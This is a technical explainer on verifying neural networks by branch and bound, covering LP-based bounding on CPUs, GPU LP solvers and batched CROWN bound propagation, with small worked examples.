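# Bounding branch-and-bound subproblems in batches on GPUs for neural network verification

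## Neural network verification by branch and bound

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves correctly on every input in some region. It belongs to formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs correct, and is mainly used in safety-critical systems such as vehicles, aircraft and industrial controllers. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property of the output, and returns either a proof that the property holds throughout the region or a counterexample, an input in the region that breaks the property. It may also run out of time without finding either.

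Early verifiers could handle only tiny networks. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) describes one earlier method that was run on networks of 6 neurons and another that struggled at 26. Verifiers have since improved largely through branch and bound, which splits a hard problem into smaller ones and proves each separately, and through running this search on graphics processors (GPUs). *Closing the Loop* (2026), which applies the technique to neural controllers, describes GPU branch and bound as the basis of the leading verifiers that can both prove and disprove properties.

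### What a verifier has to prove

In the standard form of the problem, the network f outputs a single number, and the verifier must show that f(x) ≥ 0 for every x in a given input region C.

The usual example is the robustness of an image classifier. Suppose a network computes three scores, y₀, y₁ and y₂, assigns each image to the class with the highest score, and puts a particular image in class 0. The region C contains every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most a small number ε, and the verifier must determine whether the network assigns class 0 to every image in C. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) shows how to put this problem into the standard form by adding layers to the end of the network. One layer computes the margins y₀ − y₁ and y₀ − y₂, and another outputs the smaller of the two, which is f. If f is positive throughout C, no permitted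 change to the pixels changes the label.

Testing inputs one by one cannot verify the network because there are too many of them. An image from MNIST, a standard dataset of small grey images of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, and raising or lowering each by exactly ε already gives 2⁷⁸⁴ different images. The verifier needs the minimum of f over C, or at least its sign. If every layer were linear, finding this minimum would be a linear program (LP), a standard kind of optimisation problem with fast solvers. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, point out that the nonlinear neurons between the layers make the problem NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

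Any positive number that provably lies below the minimum is enough for verification, so the exact minimum is not needed. Computing such a number is called bounding, and a bound is tighter the closer it is to the true minimum.

### ReLU neurons and the triangle relaxation

The nonlinear neuron in most of this work is the ReLU (rectified linear unit). Its input z is a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant, and its output is max(0, z), which is zero if z is negative and z otherwise.

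If a neuron's input z is never negative over the region, the neuron passes z through unchanged. If z is never positive, the neuron always outputs zero. Such neurons are stable, and they cause no difficulty because they are linear over the region. A neuron is unstable if its input can take either sign.

To sort neurons into stable and unstable, the verifier needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each hidden neuron's input, called the intermediate-layer bounds. The crudest way to get them is interval arithmetic, which starts from the range of each network input and works forward one layer at a time, assuming the worst case in every sum. The verifier treats a neuron as unstable when l < 0 < u, so loose bounds make it treat some stable neurons as unstable.

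For an unstable neuron, Ehlers replaced the bent function by three linear inequalities on its output h:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Together they enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), hence the name triangle relaxation. The true ReLU follows the two lower sides, but the relaxation allows every point in the triangle. The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is zero but h can be as high as −ul/(u − l). Narrower intermediate-layer bounds shrink the triangle.

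Once every unstable neuron has its triangle, all the constraints are linear. Minimising f under them gives a valid lower bound, because the relaxed problem contains every behaviour of the real network along with some that the network cannot produce. An LP solver can solve this problem. Bound propagation can also do so with less computation, by passing linear inequalities backward through the layers.

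A network with two inputs and two ReLUs is enough to see where this falls short. Let x₁ and x₂ each range from −1 to 1, and let

f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), with p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂.

The two ReLU outputs never add up to more than 2, so the true minimum of f is 0.5 and the property f ≥ 0 holds. Interval arithmetic puts p and q between −2 and 2. With only these ranges, the verifier must allow each ReLU to reach 2, which gives a lower bound of −1.5. The triangle relaxation gives ReLU(p) ≤ (p + 2)/2 and ReLU(q) ≤ (q + 2)/2. These upper bounds add up to x₁ + 2, which is at most 3, so the lower bound on f rises to −0.5. This is still negative, so it doesn't establish whether the property holds.

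The missing 1.0 comes from relaxing the neurons one at a time. At the input (1, 0), p and q both equal 1, and the triangles allow each neuron to output 1.5 when its real output is 1. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) makes the general point that a neuron-by-neuron relaxation is not the tightest possible, because it drops the dependencies between neurons in the same layer. Relaxing p and q jointly would recover the exact answer here, but a joint relaxation takes a lot of computation in a layer with hundreds of unstable neurons.

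### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound reduces the looseness in another way, by removing triangles. If the verifier considers only inputs for which p ≥ 0, the first neuron's output is exactly p and needs no relaxation. For the remaining inputs, where p < 0, the output is exactly zero. Each of these conditions is a split constraint. A subdomain is the input region together with the split constraints imposed so far. Subdomains are also called nodes because they form a tree with the original problem at its root.

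The verifier keeps a pool of open subdomains, which it has created but not yet proved. At the start the pool holds only the whole region, whose bound was negative. The loop then runs as follows:

1. Pick a subdomain from the pool.
2. Choose one of its unstable neurons and split it, which creates two children: one where the neuron's input is non-negative and one where it is negative.
3. Compute a lower bound on f over each child.
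4. Discard each child whose bound is positive, since the property holds there. Put the others into the pool.

If the pool runs empty, the property holds everywhere in C, because the two children of a split cover their parent. The verifier also evaluates the network at individual points as it computes lower bounds. If it finds a point in C with f(x) < 0, that counterexample disproves the property and the loop can end early.

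On the small network above, the search takes five nodes:

| Split constraints | Lower bound on f | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| none | −0.5 | split on p |
| p < 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| p ≥ 0 | −0.5 | split on q |
| p ≥ 0 and q < 0 | 0.5 | proved |
| p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 | 0.5 | proved |

Splitting on p did not improve the bound for the half with p ≥ 0, which stayed at −0.5 until the verifier also split on q. If the constant in f were 1.5 instead of 2.5, the property would be false, and a single evaluation at (1, 0), where f would equal −0.5, would disprove it without any splitting.

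The number of nodes the search needs depends strongly on which neurons the verifier splits. Bunel and colleagues quickly estimate how much splitting each unstable neuron would raise the bound, then split the one with the highest estimate. They also studied input splitting, which halves the range of one input instead of fixing the state of a neuron. It worked very well in their experiments on small problems with few inputs, but they found it often inadequate for large networks, because halving the range of one pixel out of hundreds changes little and the hidden neurons offer many more possible splits.

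Whichever neurons the verifier picks, in the worst case it must consider all 2ᵁ ways to fix the states of U unstable neurons (Zhou and colleagues), which is about a billion for 30 neurons. In practice, most branches close long before all the states are fixed. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the trees that α,β-CROWN, a leading GPU verifier, built on five image networks. The tree sizes they list range from 163 to 2,535, both for MNIST networks. A child's bound was at least as high as its parent's in 96.6% to 99.9% of cases, depending on the network. The exceptions arise because α,β-CROWN searches for a new relaxation at each node and does not always find one as good as the parent's.

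### Sound and complete

Papers do not all use the terms "sound" and "complete" in the same way. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. By these definitions, a verifier that computes only one triangle relaxation is sound but incomplete. A positive bound proves the property, but a negative bound, such as the −0.5 above, can mean either that the property is false or that the relaxation is too loose.

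Branch and bound turns an incomplete verifier into a complete one by calling it repeatedly on smaller subproblems. The method is sound if each bound is valid. It is complete because once the verifier has split every unstable neuron in a subdomain, the network is linear there, no triangle relaxations remain, and an LP gives the exact minimum.

This argument also requires the bounding method to detect when split constraints contradict each other, as *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) showed. Early work tended to overlook this condition. Suppose one neuron receives x₁ and another receives x₁ − 0.5. No input makes the first negative and the second positive, so the subdomain with those two constraints is empty and the verifier should discard it. A bounding method that ignores the constraints may instead return a negative bound for it, and if no neurons are left to split, the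 search cannot continue. LP solvers detect such contradictions automatically, but methods that use less computation need an additional mechanism to do so.

A sound verifier proves properties of the network as a mathematical function on real numbers, but a deployed network computes with rounded numbers, so the proof may not hold for it. In single precision, for example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 instead of 1. Szász and colleagues used such effects to build networks whose behaviour changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic, and every verifier they tested missed the change. Rounding also makes it less clear what counts as a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers of this yearly contest now require the input to lie exactly inside the stated region. The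 organisers rerun the network on that input in a fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count as evidence against another tool that claims a proof.

### Computing time

Completeness guarantees an answer only if the verifier has unlimited time. VNN-COMP gives each problem a timeout and caps the timeouts of a set of related problems at six hours in total, so a set of 100 can allow 3.6 minutes each. A verifier that took one second per subdomain would process 216 subdomains in that time, far too few to finish a tree with 2,535 nodes.

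A GPU can raise that number, but only when the work consists of many identical operations that can run in parallel. Its thousands of small arithmetic units operate in groups, and all the units in a group carry out the same instruction at once, each on its own data. This suits multiplying a thousand matrices of equal size. Multiplying one small matrix leaves most of the units idle, and starting the job takes just as long. A long calculation in which each step depends on the previous result gains little. LP solvers work roughly this way, and *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes them as hard to parallelise on GPUs. Subdomains come in large numbers and all share the same network, so the GPU can bound a whole batch in one pass if the bounding method applies the same matrix operations to each. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues,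 2026) reports bounding tens of thousands of subdomains at once for control problems.

The running time of a branch-and-bound search is the number of subdomains multiplied by the average time spent on each. Tighter bounds reduce the number of subdomains because branches close sooner, but they usually take longer to compute. Bunel and colleagues encountered this tradeoff when they recomputed the intermediate-layer bounds after every split. The triangle relaxations became tighter, but the overall gain did not grow in proportion to the number of bounds updated, and on some problems updating a few of the layers was enough. Batching reduces the average time per subdomain without tightening any bound, so it increases throughput, the number of subdomains bounded per second. It also changes the tradeoff, because the GPU could use the time spent tightening one bound to bound many other subdomains.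 A verifier therefore has to decide how to divide its computing time between tighter bounds and more subdomains.

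## One linear program per subdomain on a CPU

Before branch-and-bound verifiers used GPUs, most of them bounded each subdomain by solving a linear program on a CPU, often with Gurobi, a commercial general-purpose optimisation solver. This gave fairly tight bounds and detected empty subdomains, but it was slow.

### The LP for one subdomain

An LP consists of variables, a linear objective to minimise and a set of linear constraints. To bound a subdomain, the verifier creates one variable for each network input and two for each hidden neuron, its input z and its output h. It then adds these constraints:

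- Each network input stays within its range in C.
- Each neuron's input z equals the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.
- For a stable neuron, h equals z or zero. For an unstable neuron, h satisfies the three triangle inequalities.
- For a split neuron, z satisfies the split constraint, and h equals z or zero accordingly.

The two neurons in the small network from the previous section output h₁ and h₂. On the subdomain where p ≥ 0, the LP minimises 2.5 − h₁ − h₂, with h₁ = p and h₂ inside its triangle. The minimum is −0.5, at the input (1, 1). There p = 2 and q = 0, so the triangle allows h₂ = 1 although the real output is 0.

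If no values satisfy all the constraints, the solver reports that the LP is infeasible, and the verifier discards the subdomain as empty. Otherwise, the LP's minimum is the subdomain's bound. If that bound is negative, the verifier can also run the real network on the input where the LP reached its minimum. In the example, the network outputs 0.5 at (1, 1), so that input is not a counterexample.

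The triangles need intermediate-layer bounds, which an LP solver can also compute by minimising and then maximising a neuron's input z instead of f. This takes up to two LPs per neuron, and the verifier must go layer by layer because each layer's triangles depend on the bounds before it. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) estimates that, for a network with 10,000 neurons and ten MNIST images, solving 100,000 LPs at about 10 seconds each would take roughly 11 days on one CPU, without any splitting.

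Bunel and colleagues therefore tried several ways of dividing the work. Their reluBaB method recomputes every intermediate-layer bound with LPs at every node. It builds a new Gurobi model for each subdomain, adding one layer at a time and solving for that layer's bounds before adding the next. Their BaBSR method computes these bounds with fast formulas and solves only the final LP. It keeps a single Gurobi model and changes the few constraints that differ between subdomains.

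### One core per LP

The standard way to solve such an LP is the simplex method. The points that satisfy all the constraints form a many-sided solid, and if the LP has a minimum, it occurs at one of the corners. The simplex method moves from corner to neighbouring corner, improving the objective, until no neighbour is better. Each move, called a pivot, starts from the corner where the last one ended, so extra cores do little to speed up a single LP.

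An advantage of this method in branch and bound is that the solver can warm-start. A child's LP differs only slightly from its parent's, so the solver can start from the parent's solution and often needs few pivots. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* (2021), which uses Gurobi as its reference LP solver, warm-starts whenever it can, for example by starting the LP for one network output from the solution for the previous output.

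Several cores can still help by solving different LPs at the same time, but the LP-based verifiers of 2020 mostly did not do this. Xu and colleagues report that BaBSR could use only one core effectively because of Gurobi. Even when a program spreads its LPs over many cores, the gain can be modest. In *Batched First-Order Methods for Parallel LP Solving in MIP*, Blin, Gualandi and colleagues (2026) timed warm-started simplex solves of independent LPs from general integer programming problems on a machine with 56 cores. On three of the four kinds of problem, going from 8 to 32 threads made solving the whole set only 2.1 to 2.6 times faster, and 64 threads gave almost no further speedup.

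### When a tighter bound pays

If each node takes time c, a search over N nodes takes N × c. Suppose a tighter bounding method takes k times as long per node and reduces the tree from N to N′ nodes. The search is faster only if N′ × kc < N × c, which means the tree has to shrink by more than a factor of k.

In a full binary tree, each level has twice as many nodes as the one above, so removing the lowest level roughly halves the tree. A tighter bound that takes k times as long to compute must therefore remove about log₂(k) levels to break even, which is one level for k = 2 and about 6.6 for k = 100. Real trees are not full, since some branches close early, but the tighter bound must still reduce the total number of nodes by a factor of k.

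By the same rule, if the faster method finishes in fewer than k nodes, the slower one takes longer overall even if it proves the property at the root. The possible saving grows quickly for larger trees. By the worst-case formula of Zhou and colleagues, making seven more neurons stable divides the number of subproblems by 128, which is enough to justify a bound that takes 100 times as long to compute.

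More cores change c instead of N. The 2.6-fold gain that Blin and colleagues measured saves as much time as removing 1.4 levels.

### Measurements on small networks

Bunel and colleagues measured the time per node on the ACAS benchmark, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs and six layers of 50 hidden neurons. Every method ran on one core of an Intel i7 processor, with a limit of two hours per property. The table gives their average times on a subset of 20 properties. The last column is two hours divided by the time per node.

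| Method | Time per node | Nodes in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Planet | 0.0015 s | 4,800,000 |
| MIPplanet | 0.017 s | 424,000 |
| Reluplex | 0.30 s | 24,000 |
| reluBaB | 1.69 s | 4,300 |
| BaBSB | 1.81 s | 4,000 |
| BaB | 2.11 s | 3,400 |

Planet and Reluplex are earlier verifiers, and MIPplanet passes the whole problem to Gurobi as a mixed-integer linear program. BaB and BaBSB, which split the input region, and reluBaB, which splits neurons, recompute the intermediate-layer bounds with LPs at every node.

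The methods that took longest per node solved the most properties. BaBSB solved 98.4% of all 188 properties within one hour, whereas Reluplex solved 79.3% in two hours. BaBSB reached 79.3% in about a hundredth of the time Reluplex took. Each BaBSB node takes six times as long as a Reluplex node, but BaBSB was faster overall because its trees were far less than a sixth of the size.

The comparison between reluBaB and Planet isolates the effect of the bounds better, because both use the same splitting rule and the same triangle relaxation, but only reluBaB recomputes the intermediate-layer bounds after each split. Each reluBaB node takes about 1,100 times as much compute as a Planet node, so reluBaB's search tree must be about ten levels shallower for the total compute to match. reluBaB still solved significantly more properties than Planet.

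Planet and Reluplex used the open-source LP solver GLPK, while the other methods used Gurobi, which is potentially faster. Some of the lead over these older verifiers may therefore come from the solver. The choice of splits also matters. BaB and BaBSB compute bounds in the same way, but BaBSB chooses more carefully which input to split and needs about a tenth as many nodes.

### Larger networks

The same tight bounds took too long to compute on larger networks. Bunel and colleagues also tested two convolutional networks for MNIST, one with 4,804 ReLUs and a reduced version with 1,226. Each LP took more than 2 seconds on the larger network and 0.17 seconds on the reduced one. Within a one-hour limit, a verifier that solves one LP per node can bound fewer than 1,800 subdomains on the larger network and about 21,000 on the reduced one.

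Methods that solve many LPs per node can process far fewer nodes in the same time. In a first test on simple properties, reluBaB solved none within the 100-second limit. On the reduced network, it may need to solve up to 2,452 LPs to recompute all the intermediate-layer bounds at one node. Even at 0.04 seconds per LP, the first node would take about 98 seconds.

BaBSR, which solves one LP per node and uses looser intermediate-layer bounds, did much better. It beat MIPplanet on all properties of the larger network and on the easier properties of the reduced network, but MIPplanet was slightly ahead on the reduced network's hardest properties. Bunel and colleagues suspect that BaBSR's estimates of which neuron to split become unreliable deep in the tree. The search never gets that deep on the larger network.

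They also tried a compromise, BaBSRL, which uses LPs to recompute the bounds of only one layer after each split. They tested it on 81 small synthetic networks in which the neurons within a layer behave very similarly. BaBSRL beat both BaBSR, which recomputes no bounds with LPs, and reluBaB, which recomputes all of them. MIPplanet beat all three on these networks, so partial recomputation was the best only among the branch-and-bound methods.

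Xu and colleagues later timed BaBSR on networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, again on a single CPU core but with a one-hour limit. Their Base network has 3,172 ReLUs. On its "easy" properties, which are those BaBSR could solve within 800 seconds, BaBSR averaged 585 branches and 522.5 seconds, or about 0.9 seconds per branch.

They also ran a method by Jingyue Lu and M. Pawan Kumar that bounds nodes with LPs but chooses the splits with a graph neural network (GNN), whose input is a graph representing the network under verification. The GNN runs on a GPU while the LPs stay on the CPU. On the same properties, this method needed 301 branches and 312.9 seconds, or about 1.0 seconds per branch. Each branch took 16% longer, but the tree was almost half the size, so the total time fell by 40%. The cost rule applies here too, although the extra time is spent choosing better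 splits instead of computing tighter bounds.

Results on the Base network's medium properties were similar, with 1,471 branches for BaBSR and 635 for the GNN method, both at slightly under a second per branch. BaBSR was much slower on the two larger networks. On Wide, which has 6,244 ReLUs, it took about 7 seconds per branch and timed out on half of the properties. On Deep, which has only 3,756 ReLUs but more layers, it took almost 8 seconds per branch. At those speeds, the one-hour limit allows about 500 branches. A GPU method that replaced the LPs with bound propagation needed more branches than BaBSR on all these networks but was still faster overall.

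### Solving LPs on a GPU

A verifier could also keep the LPs and solve them faster. Since 2021 researchers have developed LP solvers that suit GPUs, and most of them build on a method called PDLP. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes how it works. Suppose the LP minimises cᵀx subject to Ax ≥ b, with upper and lower limits on each variable. PDLP keeps a current guess x for the variables and a list y with one non-negative price per constraint. It repeats two steps:

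1. Move x in the direction that lowers cᵀx − yᵀAx, then clip each variable to its limits.
2. Raise the price of each constraint that x violates and lower the price of each constraint that x satisfies with room to spare, but never below zero.

Each step needs only multiplications by the matrix A or its transpose and some clipping, which a GPU can do in parallel. PDLP is less accurate than a simplex solver, which stops at an exact corner, apart from rounding. PDLP's guess gradually approaches the solution, and PDLP stops when the remaining error is small enough.

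PDLP is mainly for solving single LPs that are too large for other methods. *PDLP* (2025) reports tests on very large problems where Gurobi's barrier method, an alternative to simplex, ran out of memory on all but three. Gurobi's simplex methods solved only four of the problems in 144 hours. On more ordinary LPs, PDLP's advantage shrinks or disappears. *cuPDLP.jl* (2023) reports that, at high accuracy, its GPU version was comparable in speed to Gurobi's simplex methods and slower than the barrier method. Newer versions include *cuPDLPx* (2025) and *D-PDLP* (2026), which spreads one LP over several GPUs. *D-PDLP* describes the traditional solvers as highly effective on small and medium problems. The largest verification LP in this section, for the network with 10,000 neurons, has a little over 20,000 variables. That is small compared with some modern applications, which *cuPDLPx* says reach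 billions.

A verifier needs to solve many small LPs at once. Blin and colleagues, some of whom work at NVIDIA, built a version of PDLP that does this. If all the LPs share the same matrix A, the solver can place its guesses at their solutions side by side as the columns of one matrix and multiply them all by A together. In one test, multiplying 512 columns took no longer than multiplying 32.

Subdomains of one network nearly fit this requirement. A split constraint changes only limits, so A stays the same. But recomputing the intermediate-layer bounds changes A, because A contains the slope u/(u − l) of each triangle's upper side.

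Blin and colleagues tested their GPU solver on 20 neural network verification problems. For each problem they minimised and maximised every variable to narrow its range, much like computing intermediate-layer bounds with LPs. This gave about 3,000 LPs per problem, none of which bounded a branch-and-bound node. Gurobi's simplex solver, solving them one at a time, took 380 seconds on average, or 0.13 seconds per LP. The GPU solver took 14.8 seconds, or about 5 milliseconds per LP, and the average speedup was 25.7 times.

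Blin and colleagues note that this is roughly what 26 CPU cores would achieve if the work divided perfectly between them, though their own thread timings suggest that it would not. On the GPU, about 6% of the LPs had not converged after 100,000 steps, and on one problem a quarter had not. Since an approximate answer can lie slightly above the true minimum, the solver subtracts a safety margin from each lower bound before using it.

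The speedup would probably be smaller for bounding branch-and-bound nodes. In this test Gurobi needed roughly 500 to 900 pivots per LP because each LP had a different objective. A child node keeps its parent's objective and changes only a few limits, so a warm-started simplex solver should need far fewer pivots.

The GPU solver must also detect infeasible LPs, or the verifier will keep splitting empty subdomains. Blin and colleagues identify them from how successive guesses change. *H-PDLP* (Lu and Tang, 2026) reformulates the LP so that the solver finds either a solution or a certificate that none exists, and provides a benchmark of 229 infeasible LPs.

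*B3-PWL* (Guan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) has gone furthest towards replacing the CPU. Its branch-and-bound solver solves the LPs of many nodes together on a GPU, while the CPU manages the tree. On 43 optimisation problems with piecewise-linear functions, it was on average 9.25 times faster than NVIDIA's cuOpt solver, which still solves each node's LP on the CPU. ReLU networks are also piecewise linear, but none of the 43 problems was a verification problem.

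Guan and colleagues also explain that verifiers have less use for such a solver because an optimisation solver needs the exact minimum of each LP, whereas a verifier needs only a lower bound above zero, which bound propagation can often supply without solving an LP. Gurobi remains competitive on small exact problems, however. *FocusBranch* (2026), a verifier for images in which only a few pixels change, became ten times slower on its smallest network when it used α,β-CROWN instead of Gurobi for the subproblems it could not split further.

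Some general optimisation solvers are now giving up LPs too. *GEAR* (2026) uses bound propagation from neural network verification to solve nonlinear optimisation problems. Its bounds are looser than an LP's, but it can process thousands of subproblems in one GPU step.

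## Bounding a batch of subdomains on a GPU

Bound propagation computes a lower bound without an LP solver. α,β-CROWN builds on a version called CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018. CROWN goes through the network once, from the output back to the input. At each layer it replaces f with a linear function that never exceeds f within the subdomain. Once that function depends only on the network's inputs, finding its minimum takes one line of arithmetic. The pass consists of matrix multiplications and elementwise operations, so a GPU can run it for many subdomains at once.

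On its own, CROWN usually gives looser bounds than an LP and uses only part of the information in the split constraints. Two sets of adjustable numbers, α and β, largely correct both problems.

### CROWN's backward pass

During the pass, CROWN keeps a row of coefficients A, with one entry per neuron in the current layer, and a constant c. They always satisfy f ≥ A·h + c, where h is the list of that layer's outputs. At the last hidden layer the two sides are equal, because f is a weighted sum of that layer's outputs plus a constant. CROWN then works backward, with two steps per layer.

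1. **ReLUs.** CROWN replaces each output h with a line in the neuron's input z. For a stable neuron the line is exact, either h = z or h = 0. For an unstable neuron, the choice depends on the sign of its coefficient. If the coefficient is negative, a larger h makes f smaller, so CROWN must allow for the largest possible h and uses the upper side of the triangle, h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l). If the coefficient is positive, CROWN must allow for the smallest possible h and uses a line below the ReLU, h ≥ αz, where α is any number from 0 to 1.
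2. **Weights.** The row now multiplies the inputs z, and z = Wh′ + b, where h′ is the list of outputs from the layer before. CROWN multiplies the row by the weight matrix W to get the row for h′.

If s holds the slopes of the chosen lines and t their intercepts, the two steps together are:

- new row = (A ∘ s) W
- new constant = c + A·t + (A ∘ s)·b

The symbol ∘ means multiplying entry by entry. After the first layer's weights, the row a multiplies the network's input x itself. If each input can move by at most ε from its centre value in x₀, the lower bound is

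a·x₀ − ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + c,

because each input moves to whichever end of its range makes the sum smaller.

The triangle has two lower sides, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z, and an LP uses both. CROWN uses a single line, h ≥ αz, so it has no optimisation problem to solve. α = 0 gives the first side, α = 1 gives the second, and values in between give lines between them. By default, CROWN sets α to 1 if u ≥ −l and to 0 otherwise, which picks the side that deviates less from the true ReLU.

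The small network from the earlier sections illustrates the whole pass. It computes f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), with p = x₁ + x₂ and q = x₁ − x₂, and both inputs range from −1 to 1. The row on the two ReLU outputs starts as [−1, −1], with constant 2.5. Both p and q lie between −2 and 2, so the upper side of each triangle is z/2 + 1, where z is the ReLU's input. Both coefficients are negative, so CROWN replaces both ReLUs with this line. The row on (p, q) becomes [−0.5, −0.5], and the constant falls to 2.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5. Multiplying by the weights gives −0.5(x₁ + x₂) − 0.5(x₁ − x₂) = −x₁, so the row on the inputs is [−1, 0]. The minimum of −x₁ + 0.5 is at x₁ = 1, which gives a bound of −0.5, the same as the triangle relaxation gave.

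The pass also produces an input that minimizes the linear function, here any point with x₁ = 1. The verifier can test this input as a possible counterexample, as it does with an LP's solution.

CROWN needs the intermediate-layer bounds l and u before it can build these lines, and the same backward pass can compute them. To bound a neuron's input z from below, the verifier treats z as the network's output and starts the pass there. For the upper bound, it does the same with −z. These bounds are often tighter than those from interval arithmetic because coefficients can cancel. For the sum p + q, interval arithmetic adds the two ranges and gets −4 to 4, whereas a backward pass first simplifies the sum to 2x₁ and gets −2 to 2.

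### Many subdomains in one pass

All subdomains of a verification problem share the same weights, constants and input region. They differ in which neurons the verifier has split, and therefore in some of the limits l and u. In the backward pass, these differences change only the slopes and intercepts in the first step. The verifier sets a split neuron's slope to 1 if the split makes its input non-negative, and to 0 if the split makes it negative. The intercepts are zero in both cases.

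The verifier can therefore stack the rows of N subdomains into a matrix with N rows. It multiplies each entry by the slope from its own subdomain, then multiplies the matrix by the shared weights W. The rows form a batch dimension, which is almost the only change the single-subdomain code needs.

In the example, the first split is on p. The two children have slopes (1, 0.5) and (0, 0.5) for p and q, and the GPU computes both of their input rows with one multiplication:

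```
[ -1   -0.5 ]     [ 1    1 ]     [ -1.5   -0.5 ]
[  0   -0.5 ]  ×  [ 1   -1 ]  =  [ -0.5    0.5 ]
```

Only q's line still has an intercept, so both constants are 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. The child with p ≥ 0 gets the bound 1.5 − 1.5 − 0.5 = −0.5 and stays open. The child with p < 0 gets 1.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.5 and is proved. Splitting the open child on q then proves both of its halves.

| Subdomain | Slopes for p, q | Row on (p, q) | Row on (x₁, x₂) | Constant | Bound |
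|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| whole region | 0.5, 0.5 | [−0.5, −0.5] | [−1, 0] | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| p ≥ 0 | 1, 0.5 | [−1, −0.5] | [−1.5, −0.5] | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| p < 0 | 0, 0.5 | [0, −0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0 | 1, 1 | [−1, −1] | [−2, 0] | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| p ≥ 0 and q < 0 | 1, 0 | [−1, 0] | [−1, −1] | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The five nodes take three passes, with one, two and two rows.

The backward pass takes the same number of steps for every subdomain, unlike the simplex method. The choice between the upper and lower line depends on a sign, but the GPU can compute both and keep the right one, so all its arithmetic units still follow the same instructions.

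Verifiers can also reuse software written for training neural networks. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition*, compare the backward pass to backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Both multiply by the same weights in the same order, so a verifier can call existing fast convolution routines instead of writing out each convolutional layer as a huge matrix. The verifier batches over subdomains where training batches over images. Intermediate-layer bounds can also be batched over the neurons of a layer. Combining the two kinds of batching, De Palma and colleagues computed up to 45,000 bounds at once. GPU memory limits how many subdomains fit in one pass.

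### Tuning the slopes α

In the small network, α never mattered because both ReLUs had negative coefficients. It does matter in a network with one input x between −1 and 1 that computes

g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x).

The two neurons are identical, so g is always zero, but CROWN relaxes them separately. It replaces the first with αx because its coefficient is positive, and the second with (x + 1)/2 because its coefficient is negative. The resulting linear function, (α − 0.5)x − 0.5, has a minimum of −0.5 − |α − 0.5| over the input range. The bound is −1 at the default α = 1 and also at α = 0. The best choice, α = 0.5, gives −0.5.

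Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can adjust the slopes to make the bound as high as possible. Xu and colleagues do this with gradient ascent, which moves the slopes in small steps in the direction that raises the bound. At α = 1, the bound rises as fast as α falls, so a step of size 0.1 moves α to 0.9 and the bound to −0.9. Five such steps reach the optimum. If a step takes a slope outside the range from 0 to 1, the verifier moves it back to the nearest end. In a batch, every subdomain has its own slopes, and the GPU updates all of them together.

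Each tuning step requires another backward pass and a gradient computation, so the number of steps largely determines the time per bound. Xu and colleagues took 100 steps for the whole region and up to 10 for each later subdomain, and stopped early if the bound turned positive or no longer improved. When they batched subdomains without tuning, the bounds were so loose that the GPU verifier was slightly slower than BaBSR, which solves one LP at a time. A GPU's throughput is therefore not enough if splitting hardly improves the bounds.

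### Contradictory splits and the LP fallback

CROWN only partly uses a split constraint. When the verifier restricts a neuron to p ≥ 0, CROWN treats the neuron's output as exactly p, but it still takes the final minimum over the whole input region, including points where p is negative. The bound remains valid because minimising over more points cannot raise it. It may be loose, though, and in some cases further splitting cannot fix this.

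Xu and colleagues used the network g to prove this. Splitting both of its neurons gives four subdomains:

| First neuron's input | Second neuron's input | Linear function | CROWN's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | x ≥ 0 | x − x = 0 | 0 |
| x < 0 | x < 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| x ≥ 0 | x < 0 | x − 0 = x | −1 |
| x < 0 | x ≥ 0 | 0 − x = −x | −1 |

The last two subdomains are empty, because both neurons receive the same x, but CROWN still gives them a bound of −1. With no unstable neurons left, the verifier has nothing to split and no slopes to tune, so it can never prove g ≥ 0, even though the property is true. Branch and bound with CROWN alone is therefore incomplete.

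Xu and colleagues also proved that the search becomes complete if an LP solver detects every empty subdomain that the verifier cannot split further. Their verifier, usually called Fast-and-Complete, bounds batches on the GPU until the pool holds 12,000 open subdomains, a threshold they chose because of GPU memory. It then passes those subdomains to an LP solver on the CPU. If the LP solver closes a subdomain, by proving it or finding it empty, it tries the parent next. If the parent closes too, the verifier can discard everything below it.

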